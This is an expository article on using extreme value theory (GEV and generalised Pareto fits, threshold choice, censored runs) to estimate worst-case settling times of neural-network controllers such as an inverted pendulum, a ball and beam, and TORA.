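# Extreme value theory and the worst-case settling times of neural-network controllers

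## Settling times, rare slow runs and the idea of extrapolating from maxima

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the size of events rarer than any on record, such as a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, from records that may cover only a few decades. A neural network that controls a machine usually brings it to rest quickly, but may take much longer from a few starting conditions. Engineers can use the same theory and a limited number of simulations to estimate how much longer.

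A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod that stands on a cart and falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, simulated one controlled by a small neural network with 20 neurons in two hidden layers. The network receives the rod's angle from the vertical and how fast that angle is changing, and it outputs a push. The push changes the angle, and the new angle goes back into the network, so the pendulum and network form a closed loop.

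A run is one simulation of the closed loop. The starting state has an angle of up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) to either side and an angular velocity of up to 1 radian per second in either direction. A random disturbance, with a new value every tenth of a second, adds to the push or subtracts from it. The settling region is a small box around the upright position at rest, where the angle and angular velocity are both within 0.05 of zero (about 3 degrees for the angle). The settling time is the time after which the pendulum stays inside that box, so a pendulum that swings through the upright position and out the other side has not settled yet. All times are simulated time, not the time the computer takes to run the simulation.

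Some starting states are harder than others. In this pendulum model the pull of gravity grows with the sine of the angle, while the effect of the push shrinks with the cosine. At 1 radian a push has only 54% of the effect it has near the top, and a pendulum that leans that far and is still moving outward needs a strong push just to stop it falling faster. The network adds irregularities too, because training gives it good outputs on most states but does not guarantee them on the rest. In the experiments of *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021), networks with better test accuracy gave more stable closed loops on average, yet some very accurate ones still failed to stabilise the system consistently. A good average therefore does not rule out slow runs.

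### Three meanings of "worst case"

That 2021 paper and its successor, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), both use the term "worst-case failure" for the largest final distance from the target among 100 simulated runs. This is a perfectly usable statistic, but run number 101 could do worse. Someone who reads "worst case" in a safety document probably has something stronger in mind. At least three different questions go by the name:

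- What is the longest settling time over all allowed starting states and disturbances, however improbable? This is the true worst case.
- What settling time does a random run exceed with only some small probability, say 1 in 10,000? This is a high quantile of the settling-time distribution.
- How long will the slowest of the next *m* runs take?

The true worst case depends on which disturbances the simulation allows, however unlikely they are. For example, the simulation allows a disturbance that pushes the pendulum the same way, at nine tenths of full strength or more, for two seconds. This takes 20 consecutive draws from the top twentieth of the range, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶, so no feasible number of random runs will include it. Such a case matters in practice if real disturbances can keep pushing in one direction, as a steady wind easily does, but not if they are independent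 jolts.

Mathematical proof is the natural way to bound the true worst-case settling time. *State-Feedback Control of Logistic-Based Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) derives such a bound for a conventional controller using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the system approaches its target. In simulations of the linearised closed loop, the bound was within 1% of the actual settling time for the least favourable starting directions and up to about 16% too long for others. A bound this tight depends on equations simple enough to yield a formula.

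A high quantile depends on the distribution that supplies the starting states and disturbances. If the network never got the pendulum upright from a tiny patch of starting states, one millionth of the allowed square, the true worst case would be infinite. With starting states drawn evenly from the square, 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of hitting the patch, and the settling time exceeded once in 10,000 runs would barely change. If the real cart tended to start near that patch, the quantile would be right for the simulation but badly wrong for the cart. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan note that their own estimates hold only for the population they sampled or the operating conditions they observed.

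The maximum of the next *m* runs differs from the quantile, though people sometimes confuse the two. If runs exceed a level once in 10,000 on average, the chance that at least one of the next 10,000 runs exceeds it is about 63%. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure that none of those runs exceeds the level must choose a much higher one, which runs exceed about once in 195,000.

Extreme value theory directly answers the questions about the quantile and the next *m* runs, since both concern the upper tail of a single distribution that has been sampled. It can estimate the true worst case only if the tail has an upper limit and random runs land close enough to that limit, often enough, to reveal where it is. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) attempt this for a related quantity, the largest rate of change of a Lyapunov function over a region. They have to assume that the function has an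 isolated peak of a regular shape, with no plateau, and that their sampling procedure has converged to its long-run distribution, so they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". Estimating the worst-case settling time would need similar assumptions and an argument that the dynamics satisfy them.

### Why maxima have a limiting family

If we simulate many batches of 10,000 runs and record only the longest settling time in each, the recorded maxima vary from batch to batch. For large batches, their distribution mostly doesn't depend on the details of the pendulum and the network. Caires (2011), in *Extreme Value Analysis*, a guide to wave statistics for the World Meteorological Organization, compares this with the central limit theorem. The average of many independent draws follows a bell curve, more or less regardless of how the single draws are distributed, and the maximum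 of many draws likewise follows a distribution from a standard family.

The slowest of 10,000 runs is also the slowest of 100 batch maxima, each taken over 100 runs. So if the distribution of the maximum approaches a fixed form as batches grow, the maximum of several draws from that form must have the same form, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Very few distributions meet this requirement. Fisher and Tippett (1928) wrote it as an equation in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution*, and their solutions took three forms. Two belong to a family with a free parameter, one for each sign of the parameter, and the third is the limit of that family as the parameter goes to zero. Later authors combined all three in the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution.

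The three types differ in what happens as the number of runs grows:

- With a bounded tail there is a longest possible settling time, the endpoint. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to it.
- With an exponential tail there is no endpoint, and each tenfold increase adds about the same number of seconds to the slowest run.
- With a heavy tail each tenfold increase multiplies the slowest time by about the same factor.

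A made-up example shows how much the extrapolation depends on the type of tail. Suppose the slowest of 1,000 runs typically takes 5 seconds and the slowest of 10,000 typically takes 6. Three different tails fit both figures but give different predictions for the slowest of ten million runs. If the tail is exponential, each tenfold increase in runs adds one second, which gives 9 seconds. If it is heavy, each tenfold increase adds 20%, which gives about 10.4 seconds. If it is bounded, with each tenfold increase halving the gap to an endpoint at 7 seconds, the prediction is just under 6.9 seconds.

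The theorem restricts what limit the maxima can approach, but does not guarantee that they approach one. Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017), in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, warn that even independent draws from a continuous distribution can fit none of the three types. Where a limit does exist, *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) notes that the speed of convergence depends on how closely the tail of the original distribution already resembles the limiting one. A batch size that works for one controller may therefore be too small for another.

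### From floods to program timing to controllers

Leonard Tippett came to the subject through his work at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, where he noticed that the strength of a thread depends on its weakest fibres, which makes thread strength a problem about minima. Maurice Fréchet had published on the largest of many values a year before Fisher and Tippett, and Boris Gnedenko worked out in 1943 which distributions lead to which type. The central result is now called the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem.

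Hydrologists were early users of extreme value theory. Gumbel (1941), in *The Return Period of Flood Flows*, studied the return period, the average wait between floods of at least a given size. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and 300 in the United Kingdom, according to Caires's companion report on water levels. The Dutch government then decided to build its sea dikes high enough that the chance of a flood in any year would be 1 in 10,000. This was difficult to estimate because there were only 100 years of observations, as de Haan (2012) notes in *Introduction extreme value theory (EVT)*. An analysis from the Dutch weather institute KNMI describes the task as extrapolation over no less than two orders of magnitude in probability.

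Observations in wave and flood data are not independent. One storm produces many high waves, for example, so Caires treats peaks less than 48 hours apart as parts of the same storm. Simulated controller runs can be made independent by drawing a new starting state and disturbance sequence for each one. A simulation can also produce more data on demand, while wave records accumulate only in real time.

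Around 2000, researchers began applying the method in computing. A real-time system, such as the software in an engine controller, has to finish each task before a deadline, so its designers need to know the longest time a program can take. Burns and Edgar, in *Predicting Computation Time for Advanced Processor Architectures*, wrote that analysis of the program and processor is always safe but had become prohibitively complex or too pessimistic for modern hardware, while measurement is easy but optimistic, because the longest time seen in testing may not be the longest in use. They proposed fitting an extreme value distribution to the measurements. Edgar and Burns (2001), in *Statistical Analysis of WCET for Scheduling*, then estimated a worst-case time at a stated level of confidence and worked out what that confidence implied for meeting deadlines.

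Two decades of argument followed, and much of it also applies to controllers. Burns and Edgar first fitted the GEV distribution, which covers all three types, but their 2001 paper used only the exponential type, known as the Gumbel distribution. Edgar later conceded that no single type may suit every program, and other researchers found all three in real timing data. Jiménez Gil and colleagues note that the actual worst-case execution time is seldom known, so there is little to check an estimate against. They add that the exceedance probability in the fitted model usually differs from how often programs exceed the estimate in practice, because test cases are incomplete and the analyst has to make choices. This is a serious objection because the method's main appeal is that it attaches a probability to its estimate.

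Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan applied the approach, previously used for program timing, to machine learning, and they believe their study was the first of its kind. Most of their cases concern the computing time needed to train ordinary models such as decision trees. The last three are neural controllers: one for the pendulum, one that brings a ball to rest in the middle of a tilting beam, and one for a standard test system called TORA, in which a rotating actuator steadies an oscillator. For these controllers, "convergence time" means the settling time of the closed loop. The extrapolations worked better for the controllers than for training, though not consistently well.

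The case for extrapolating with a tail model gets stronger as each simulation run takes longer, but slower simulations also leave fewer runs to fit the model to. For the pendulum, simulating more is a reasonable alternative, since 10,000 runs took 2 minutes and 35 seconds. At that pace, 100 million runs, enough to see a one-in-a-million event about a hundred times, would take 18 days. The TORA runs took about sixteen times as long, so the same number would take more than nine months. A detailed model of an aircraft would presumably be far slower than either.

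Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no later paper that fits an extreme value distribution to settling times. Recent papers apply the theory to related problems instead. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, use it to estimate maxima over the possible executions of a program, mainly to measure how much secret information leaks. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in training controllers. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) applies it to disturbances in a simulated chemical process, where the aim was to exceed a temperature limit in no more than 0.1% of time steps. A controller that assumed light-tailed disturbances exceeded the limit in 0.72% of steps. One with a fitted extreme value tail exceeded it in 0.11%, but had to keep about twice as far from the limit on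 average.

Other control researchers do not use a tail model. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) validates a learned controller with 150,000 independent closed-loop runs and derives a probabilistic bound directly from the worst results for stability and constraint violation.

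## How simulations become a sample of settling times

To build a sample of settling times, an analyst chooses a probability distribution for the starting states and disturbances, then runs thousands of simulations. In each run, the simulator draws a new starting state and disturbance sequence and simulates the closed loop up to the simulation horizon. It then records the settling time, which is the last moment the state was outside the settling region.

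### One run of the pendulum

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan describe the pendulum with two equations, in which a prime means "rate of change of":

θ′ = ω

ω′ = sin θ − (u + d) cos θ

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, ω is the angular velocity, u is the network's push and d is the disturbance. All the random draws are uniform, with θ and ω between −1 and 1 and each new value of d between −0.1 and 0.1.

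The simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. Euler's method, the simplest scheme, updates each variable by adding 0.02 times its current rate of change. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 0.5 radians, the network's push is 1.5 and the disturbance is 0.05. The angular acceleration is then sin 0.5 − 1.55 cos 0.5, or about −0.88. After one step the angular velocity is −0.018, and the pendulum has started to rise. The network receives the new state and outputs a new push, and the cycle repeats until the run stops at 30 seconds, after 1,500 steps.

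A run uses 302 random numbers, two for the starting state and 300 for the disturbances. These numbers determine everything in the run, including its settling time. Most of the disturbances come after the pendulum has settled, since even the slowest of the 10,000 runs settled in 3.4 seconds. These later disturbances affect the settling time only if they push the pendulum out of the region again.

The distribution of starting states affects how many slow runs turn up. With uniform draws, only about 50 of 10,000 pendulum runs start with both the angle and the angular velocity beyond 0.9 in the same direction, so that the pendulum is leaning far over and still falling. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* instead placed all 100 starting states at the edge of the region that supplied the training data, where the networks may be less accurate and the system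 harder to control. This is an efficient way to look for problems, but a quantile from such a sample applies only to starts at the edge. Reweighting the runs cannot give the quantile for ordinary use, because none started further in.

The procedure is the same for the other two systems, which have more state variables. TORA is a cart on a spring, and the controller steadies it by turning a weight mounted on the cart.

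| | Inverted pendulum | Ball and beam | TORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers in the network | 2, with 20 neurons in total | 5, with 106 neurons in total | 1, with a single neuron |
| Starting box | Angle and angular velocity within ±1 | Ball position and velocity within ±1, beam angle within ±0.2, beam angular velocity within ±0.1 | Cart position and velocity within ±1, weight's angle and angular velocity within ±0.5 |
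| Disturbance | Within ±0.1 | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.01 |
| Settling region | Both variables within ±0.05 | All four variables within ±0.05 | All four variables within ±0.1 |
| Simulation horizon | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Computing time for 10,000 runs | 2 min 35 s | 11 min 33 s | 40 min 50 s |

TORA needs a long horizon because the turning weight can push the cart with at most a tenth of the force that the spring exerts at a displacement of 1. All three simulations use the same time step, so a TORA run has 15,000 steps, ten times as many as the others. Per step, the ball and beam took the most computation, almost three times as much as TORA. TORA's network has only a single neuron, so if its output layer is linear, as is usual, it gives a constant output on one side of a plane through the state space and linear feedback on the other.

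The ball-and-beam controller comes from *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, in which Dutta, Jha and colleagues sample starting states, simulate a fixed number of steps from each, and adjust the network's weights to reduce a cost function summed over all the samples. For controllers that must settle, the cost grows with the state's distance from the target set at each step. Because training reduces the sum, it can produce a network that settles quickly from most of the sampled states and slowly from a few.

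### Why settling times jump

Dutta and colleagues distinguish reachability, where the state enters the target set at some point, from region stability, where it enters and then stays forever. Settling time corresponds to region stability. It is a last-exit time, and a very small change in the motion can change it abruptly.

Suppose a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, reaches a turning point once a second, on alternate sides, and loses half its amplitude each time. We count it as settled once its displacement stays within 0.05. If we release it from rest at 0.799, its fourth turning point is at 0.04994, which is within the limit, so it settles at 3.35 seconds, on the way back from the third turning point. If we release it from 0.801 instead, the fourth turning point is at 0.05006, which is outside the limit, and the settling time is 4.02 seconds. Increasing the starting displacement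 by a quarter of a percent adds two thirds of a second to the settling time.

When released from rest, this oscillator never has a settling time between 3.35 and 4.00 seconds. If the starting displacement is uniform between 0 and 1, the slowest fifth of runs settle between 4.00 and 4.21 seconds, and the next two fifths between 3.00 and 3.35. Fitting a tail to all times above 3.2 seconds would therefore mean fitting one smooth curve to two separate clumps. Random starting velocities and disturbances shift the timing of the swings and fill in the gaps, but the jumps remain in individual runs.

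Changes in the system have the same effect as changes in the starting state. Course notes from the University of Illinois plot settling time against the damping ratio, which is 0 for an oscillator that swings forever and 1 for one that just avoids overshooting. With a 5% band, the settling time jumps at ratios of about 0.7, 0.44 and 0.3, where one more swing leaves the band, even though the motions at 0.68 and 0.70, for example, look almost identical. Slightly retraining a controller could therefore noticeably change its settling times from some starting states, even if the system moves in nearly the same way.

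Textbook formulas avoid the jumps by using the envelope, a smooth curve that follows the shrinking size of the swings. In *On the Settling and Response Times of Underdamped Second-Order Systems*, Mohamed Ali (2011) compared one such formula with actual settling times and found errors from −8% to +27%, averaging about +7%. Errors of this size are too large for tail estimates, because the slowest pendulum run took only 17% longer than the 2.9 seconds at which Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan began their tail fit.

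A different definition of settling time removes the jumps. *Optimal damping adapted to a set of initial conditions* (2024) defines the settling time of an oscillator as the time its energy takes to fall to a threshold. The energy of an undisturbed damped oscillator never rises, so it crosses the threshold only once. For a neural closed loop, the analyst would first have to find a quantity that behaves this way, and disturbances could still push it back up. The box is also probably what the engineer cares about. If the analyst keeps the box, they can store the trajectories and recompute the settling times with a box 2% larger and 2% smaller. If the slowest times change a lot, they depend on trajectories that only just leave the box or only just stay inside it.

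### Time steps and ties

With a time step of 0.02 seconds, every recorded settling time is a multiple of 0.02 seconds unless the simulator interpolates. Only about 25 such values lie between 2.9 and 3.4 seconds. If a few percent of the pendulum runs settle in that range, several hundred runs are spread over those values, so many have identical settling times.

The generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), the usual model for the amounts by which the slowest runs exceed a threshold, is continuous, so it does not allow ties. In *Discrete Extremes*, Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) studied a discrete version that gives each grid value the probability the continuous version gives to the interval from that value to the next. In their simulations, the discrete version did better when there were many ties and about the same otherwise. They expect little difference when the tail is wide compared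 with the grid. The fitted tails have scales of about 75 time steps for TORA and 25 for the ball and beam, but only about five for the pendulum, so ties are mostly a concern for the pendulum. Their method also covers only tails without an upper limit, which is a drawback if the settling time is bounded.

One recent estimator of the shape parameter is undefined when two observations are equal, because it uses the logarithms of the gaps between observations (Belzile and Davison, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, 2026).

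Avoiding ties is easier than modeling them. The simulator computes the state at the last step outside the region and at the first step inside, and can interpolate between them to estimate when the state crossed the edge. Interpolation does not help if the state leaves the region and returns between two steps, but this should be very rare. In the oscillator above, it could happen only if a turning point passed the edge by less than about 0.00003.

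### Runs that have not settled when the simulation stops

A non-settling run might have settled a little later, or it might never have settled. The pendulum might come to rest at a slight lean outside the box, or keep swinging around it. It might also fall, go all the way round in the simulation and stop upright at an angle of 2π, which is outside the box unless the program treats 2π as zero.

When a run has not settled by the horizon, the analyst knows only that its settling time is longer than the horizon. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping these runs, or recording the horizon as their settling time, risks underestimating settling times. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, point out that both shortcuts systematically underestimate true running times when computer programs hit a time limit.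 *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) likewise warns that a model fitted to such data can substantially underestimate the true mean.

The effect on a fitted tail is harder to predict, because recording the horizon as the settling time can distort the tail in either direction. Suppose 300 pendulum runs exceed 2.9 seconds by an average of 0.1 seconds, and five more never settle and are recorded at the horizon of 30 seconds. The average excess rises from 0.1 to 0.54 seconds, and the fit will probably show a heavy tail that the settled runs don't support. If the horizon had been only 3.2 seconds, the slowest runs would all be recorded as 3.2 seconds, and the fit could show a bounded tail whose endpoint is just the time when the simulation stopped.

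The better treatment is to estimate the probability of not settling separately, and fit the tail only to the runs that settle. If q is the probability that a run never settles, then for any time t:

P(settling time > t) = q + (1 − q) × P(settling time > t, given that the run settles)

If five of 10,000 runs never settle, q is about 0.0005. Suppose the analyst wants the time that one run in 1,000 exceeds. Non-settling runs already account for half of those cases, so the answer is the time that about one in 2,000 settled runs exceeds. No finite time is exceeded by only one run in 10,000, because the non-settling runs alone exceed any time limit five times as often.

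Medical statisticians make the same split between patients who will eventually relapse and those who never will. Beirlant, Bladt and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation*, note that ignoring the cured patients makes the tail of the relapse times look much too heavy. They estimate the cured fraction and the tail together. This is difficult because both affect the far end of the distribution, so different combinations can fit a finite sample almost equally well. They therefore penalize cured fractions that are far from a simpler estimate.

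For simulations with a single horizon, the simple estimate of q is the share of runs that have not settled by the end. It approaches the true q as the sample grows only if the horizon is at least as long as the longest finite settling time. With a shorter horizon, it also includes slow runs that would have settled later. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) describes a test for this problem based on the gap between the longest time observed and the longest completed one. Here, the gap between the horizon and the longest observed settling time is 26.6 seconds for the pendulum and 186.5 for TORA, but only 10.7 for the ball and beam, whose slowest settled run took 19.3 of its 30 seconds.

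In simulation, unlike in medicine, the analyst can save the final state of each unsettled run, continue it for ten times as long, and record the actual settling times of those that then settle. A run that re-enters the region at 29.9 seconds and is still there at the 30-second horizon looks settled, although it might have left again at 30.1. To avoid this error, the analyst can require every run to have stayed inside the region for some minimum time and continue those that have not.

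Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan mention no non-settling runs, and their longest times are well below the horizons, so they cannot have recorded the horizon as the settling time of any run. If all 10,000 pendulum runs settled, the rule of three, which they describe, gives a 95% upper confidence limit for q of three divided by the number of runs, or 3 in 10,000. One run in 5,000 could still never settle, in which case the true settling time exceeded once in 10,000 runs would be infinite. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs that all settle, or just under eight minutes of computing for the pendulum.

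Sometimes a proof can show that q is zero. Dutta and colleagues computed sets guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop could reach, and used them to prove that a series of benchmark systems converge to a target set. Checking that a system stays in the target set took from under three seconds to almost two hours. In these closed loops, a second neural network trained on simulated data replaces the physical system, so the proofs carry over to the original equations only if that network is accurate enough.

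## Fitting a distribution to the slowest runs

After setting aside the runs that did not settle, the analyst can fit a tail to the remaining settling times in two ways. The block-maxima method divides the runs into groups and fits a distribution to the longest settling time from each group. The threshold method fits a distribution to all settling times above a cutoff. Both rely on the same limit theorem and estimate the same shape parameter.

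### The limit theorem and the GEV distribution

Let F(z) be the probability that a run settles by time z. The slowest of n independent runs settles by time z only if all n do, which has probability F(z)ⁿ. For any fixed z, this probability shrinks to zero as n grows, unless every run is certain to settle by then. To get a useful limit, we have to subtract a constant bₙ from the slowest settling time Mₙ and divide the result by a positive constant aₙ.

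The theorem needs three conditions. The runs must be independent, they must all have the same distribution F, and for some choice of constants the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ must converge to a limit that is not concentrated at a single value. The limit is then always a GEV distribution:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ shifts the distribution, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines the type of tail. The formula applies wherever the term in square brackets is positive. At ξ = 0, it becomes its limiting form, exp{−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)}.

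Simulated runs can meet the first two conditions. The third depends on the unknown F, and no finite sample can prove that it holds. It is still usually a reasonable assumption, because a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy it (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*).

The exponential type, ξ = 0, is the Gumbel distribution. A positive shape gives the heavy-tailed Fréchet type, whose mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. A negative shape gives the bounded type, the reversed Weibull. Its bracket falls to zero at the endpoint:

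z = μ − σ/ξ

With a location of 3.0 seconds, a scale of 0.1 and a shape of −0.2, the endpoint is 3.5 seconds. With a shape of −0.1 instead, it is 4.0 seconds, so a small error in the shape can change the endpoint a lot.

### Block maxima

With 10,000 runs, the block-maxima method could go as follows:

1. Divide the runs into 100 blocks of 100.
2. Keep the longest settling time in each block and discard the other 9,900 times.
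3. Fit μ, σ and ξ to the 100 maxima by maximum likelihood.
4. Convert the result back to single runs. A block maximum stays below z with probability F(z)¹⁰⁰, so F(z) is approximately G(z)^(1/100).

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability density. For each maximum zᵢ, let tᵢ = [1 + ξ(zᵢ − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). The computer searches for the values of μ, σ and ξ that maximise the sum of (1 + ξ) log tᵢ − tᵢ − log σ over all 100 maxima.

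This method wastes data. If two of the slowest runs fall in the same block, it discards the faster one, while a block with no very slow runs still contributes its maximum. On average, only about 64 of the 100 slowest runs are block maxima. The other 36 or so maxima are runs outside the slowest 100.

Blocks make sense for river data, where a year is a natural unit and the record may contain only annual maxima. Simulated runs have no such unit, so the grouping is arbitrary, and shuffling the runs before dividing them changes the maxima and the fit. The analyst also has to choose a block size. Larger blocks bring the distribution of the maxima closer to the GEV limit but leave fewer maxima to fit. Bücher and Zhou wrote in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (2018) that they knew of no research on how to choose the size.

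### Exceedances over a threshold

The threshold method keeps every settling time X above a threshold u and models the excess, X − u. For a high threshold, the excesses approximately follow a GPD:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σᵤ), the exponential distribution. If ξ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than −σᵤ/ξ, so the endpoint is u − σᵤ/ξ. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* (Drees, Ferreira and de Haan, 2004) notes that this approximation becomes exact in the limit if and only if the GEV limit for maxima exists, so the threshold method needs no assumption about F beyond the existence of that limit.

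The analyst fits σᵤ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, and estimates the probability of exceeding u as the fraction of runs that exceed it. If 500 of 10,000 runs exceed u, the estimated probability that a run takes longer than u + y is 0.05 times the GPD expression above.

The link between the two sets of parameters follows from the limit theorem. For a large block of n runs, F(z)ⁿ is close to G(z). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log F(z) is close to −(1 − F(z)) when F(z) is near 1, gives:

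P(X > z) ≈ (1/n) [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing the value of this expression at u + y by its value at u gives the GPD, with the same shape ξ and the scale:

σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ)

Both descriptions therefore have the same endpoint. Setting z = μ shows that about one run in n takes longer than the location μ to settle. Since μ depends on the block size n, GEV parameters are hard to interpret without knowing n. If ξ = 0, for example, making the blocks ten times as large raises μ by 2.3σ.

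Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan chose the threshold method because they considered blocks more appropriate for seasonal data. However, they report a location, scale and shape, which are GEV parameters, and give no block size. For TORA, the location is 110.2 seconds, the scale 1.5 seconds and the shape 0.0, with a threshold of 105.1 seconds. They also estimate that one run in 1,000 exceeds 111.6 seconds. With these numbers, the formula for P(X > z) gives a block of about 400 runs and a threshold that roughly 7% of runs exceed. If the shape is exactly zero, the GPD scale is also 1.5 seconds. But the reported 0.0 could be rounded from any shape between −0.05 and 0.05, and as the shape increases over that range, the GPD scale falls from about 1.8 to 1.2 seconds.

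The printed threshold for the ball and beam, 17.5 seconds, is probably a misprint. It is higher than the time that one run in 1,000 exceeds, which is reportedly 17.4 seconds. Both numbers could be right only if fewer than one run in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, which would leave fewer than ten of the 10,000 runs for fitting the distribution.

Whether thresholds or blocks use the data more efficiently depends on F, though engineers often assume that thresholds do. Bücher and Zhou compared the methods for shapes between −0.5 and 0.5, in cases where both approximations improve at the same rate. With as many blocks as exceedances, the block estimates varied less but had more bias. When each method used its best number of blocks or exceedances, thresholds with maximum likelihood had the smallest overall error. In practice nobody knows the best number, so the analyst has to choose a threshold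 by other means.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold biases the fit by including ordinary runs that do not follow the tail model, but raising it too far leaves so few runs that the estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next.

Two standard plots help to find a compromise. Both use the fact that if the excesses over u follow a GPD, the excesses over any higher threshold v do too, with the same shape and a scale of σᵤ + ξ(v − u). The mean excess over v is then:

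[σᵤ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ), provided that ξ < 1

If the excesses over a threshold v follow a generalized Pareto distribution, their mean is a straight line in v. The mean residual life plot shows the average excess at each threshold, and the analyst picks the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight. The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a heavy tail and falls for a bounded one. For example, with a shape parameter of −0.2, the mean excess drops by a sixth of a second for every second added to the threshold.

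The parameter-stability plot shows the fitted shape at each threshold, with its confidence interval. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the shape stays roughly constant. Choosing a threshold this way takes subjective judgement, as *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) acknowledges. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same data, so they tend to move together and can look stable by accident. They can also fail to stabilise. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) discusses a well-known record of 154 peak flows on the River Nidd, where low thresholds give a shape of about 0.5, which suggests a very heavy tail, and high thresholds give about −0.5, which suggests a firm upper limit.

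Automatic rules for choosing the threshold can disagree widely. Belzile and Davison applied more than a dozen of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution each time. The rules kept between 34 and 663 exceedances and gave shape estimates from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimates of the 100-year rainfall varied much less, from 108 to 125 millimetres. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because the tails of most distributions approach their limiting form gradually.

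Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan chose the threshold using the mean residual life plot and a simple rule. They start at the mean settling time plus two standard deviations. If the fit is not valid, they lower the threshold in small steps until the fit is valid or the threshold reaches the mean plus one standard deviation. They write that the starting threshold leaves 4.56% of the data in the tail, but this figure counts both tails of a normal distribution. The upper tail alone has about 2.3%, or 230 of 10,000 runs, and the lowest threshold leaves about 16%, or 1,600. Settling times need not be normal, and for some distributions the starting threshold does not work. If they were uniform, for example, no run would exceed it.

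The rule also keeps roughly the same share of runs regardless of how many there are. Belzile and Davison advise against this because the bias disappears only if the threshold moves further into the tail as the sample grows. With ten times as many pendulum runs, the rule would give a more precise estimate with about the same bias.

The test of validity is also weak. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan give three examples of an invalid fit: a shape of 1 or more, negative predicted times, and predicted times that decrease as the number of runs increases. A correctly computed GPD tail never predicts a time below its threshold, and its predictions never decrease with more runs, so the last two can only reveal errors in the computation. A poor fit can easily meet the remaining condition, a shape below 1. They accepted a fit with a shape of 0.9 for the training time of logistic regression models.

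### Why searching for a good fit understates uncertainty

Suppose three unusually slow runs push the fitted shape parameter above 1 at the starting threshold. The analyst rejects that fit, lowers the threshold, and accepts a later fit that looks more ordinary. The software computes a standard error as if the analyst had fixed the final threshold before seeing any data. A different sample might have led the analyst to a different threshold, and the standard error doesn't account for this variation.

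Murphy and colleagues measured the effect with their own automatic search, which picks the threshold with the smallest average gap between the fitted and observed quantiles. They simulated 500 data sets of 1,000 values each from a distribution with an exact GPD tail and estimated three high quantiles. A single value has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the highest of these. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the chosen threshold as known contained the true quantile only 79% to 83% of the time.

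Their remedy is a double bootstrap, which resamples the original data many times, repeats the threshold search on each resample, and then simulates new excesses from each fitted tail to include the uncertainty in its parameters. This brought coverage back to 94% or 95% but made the intervals about 50% to 60% wider. For samples of 2,000 normally distributed values, coverage rose from 51–75% to 76–87%, which is still too low. The excesses of normal data approach the GPD limit so slowly that the fit stays biased at any realistic threshold, and wider intervals only partly compensate for that bias.

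With a simulator, the analyst can more simply choose the threshold using one batch of runs and fit the tail to a fresh batch. Because the second batch wasn't used to choose the threshold, the usual standard errors apply to the fit, though they don't account for any bias in the model. For the pendulum, another 10,000 runs take less than three minutes.

### How uncertain the shape is

Even with a suitable threshold fixed in advance, the shape is difficult to estimate. Drees and colleagues show that with k exceedances, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches (1 + ξ)²/k. If the true shape is zero, the standard error is therefore 1/√k:

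| Exceedances | Standard error of the shape | 95% interval around an estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.045 | −0.09 to 0.09 |

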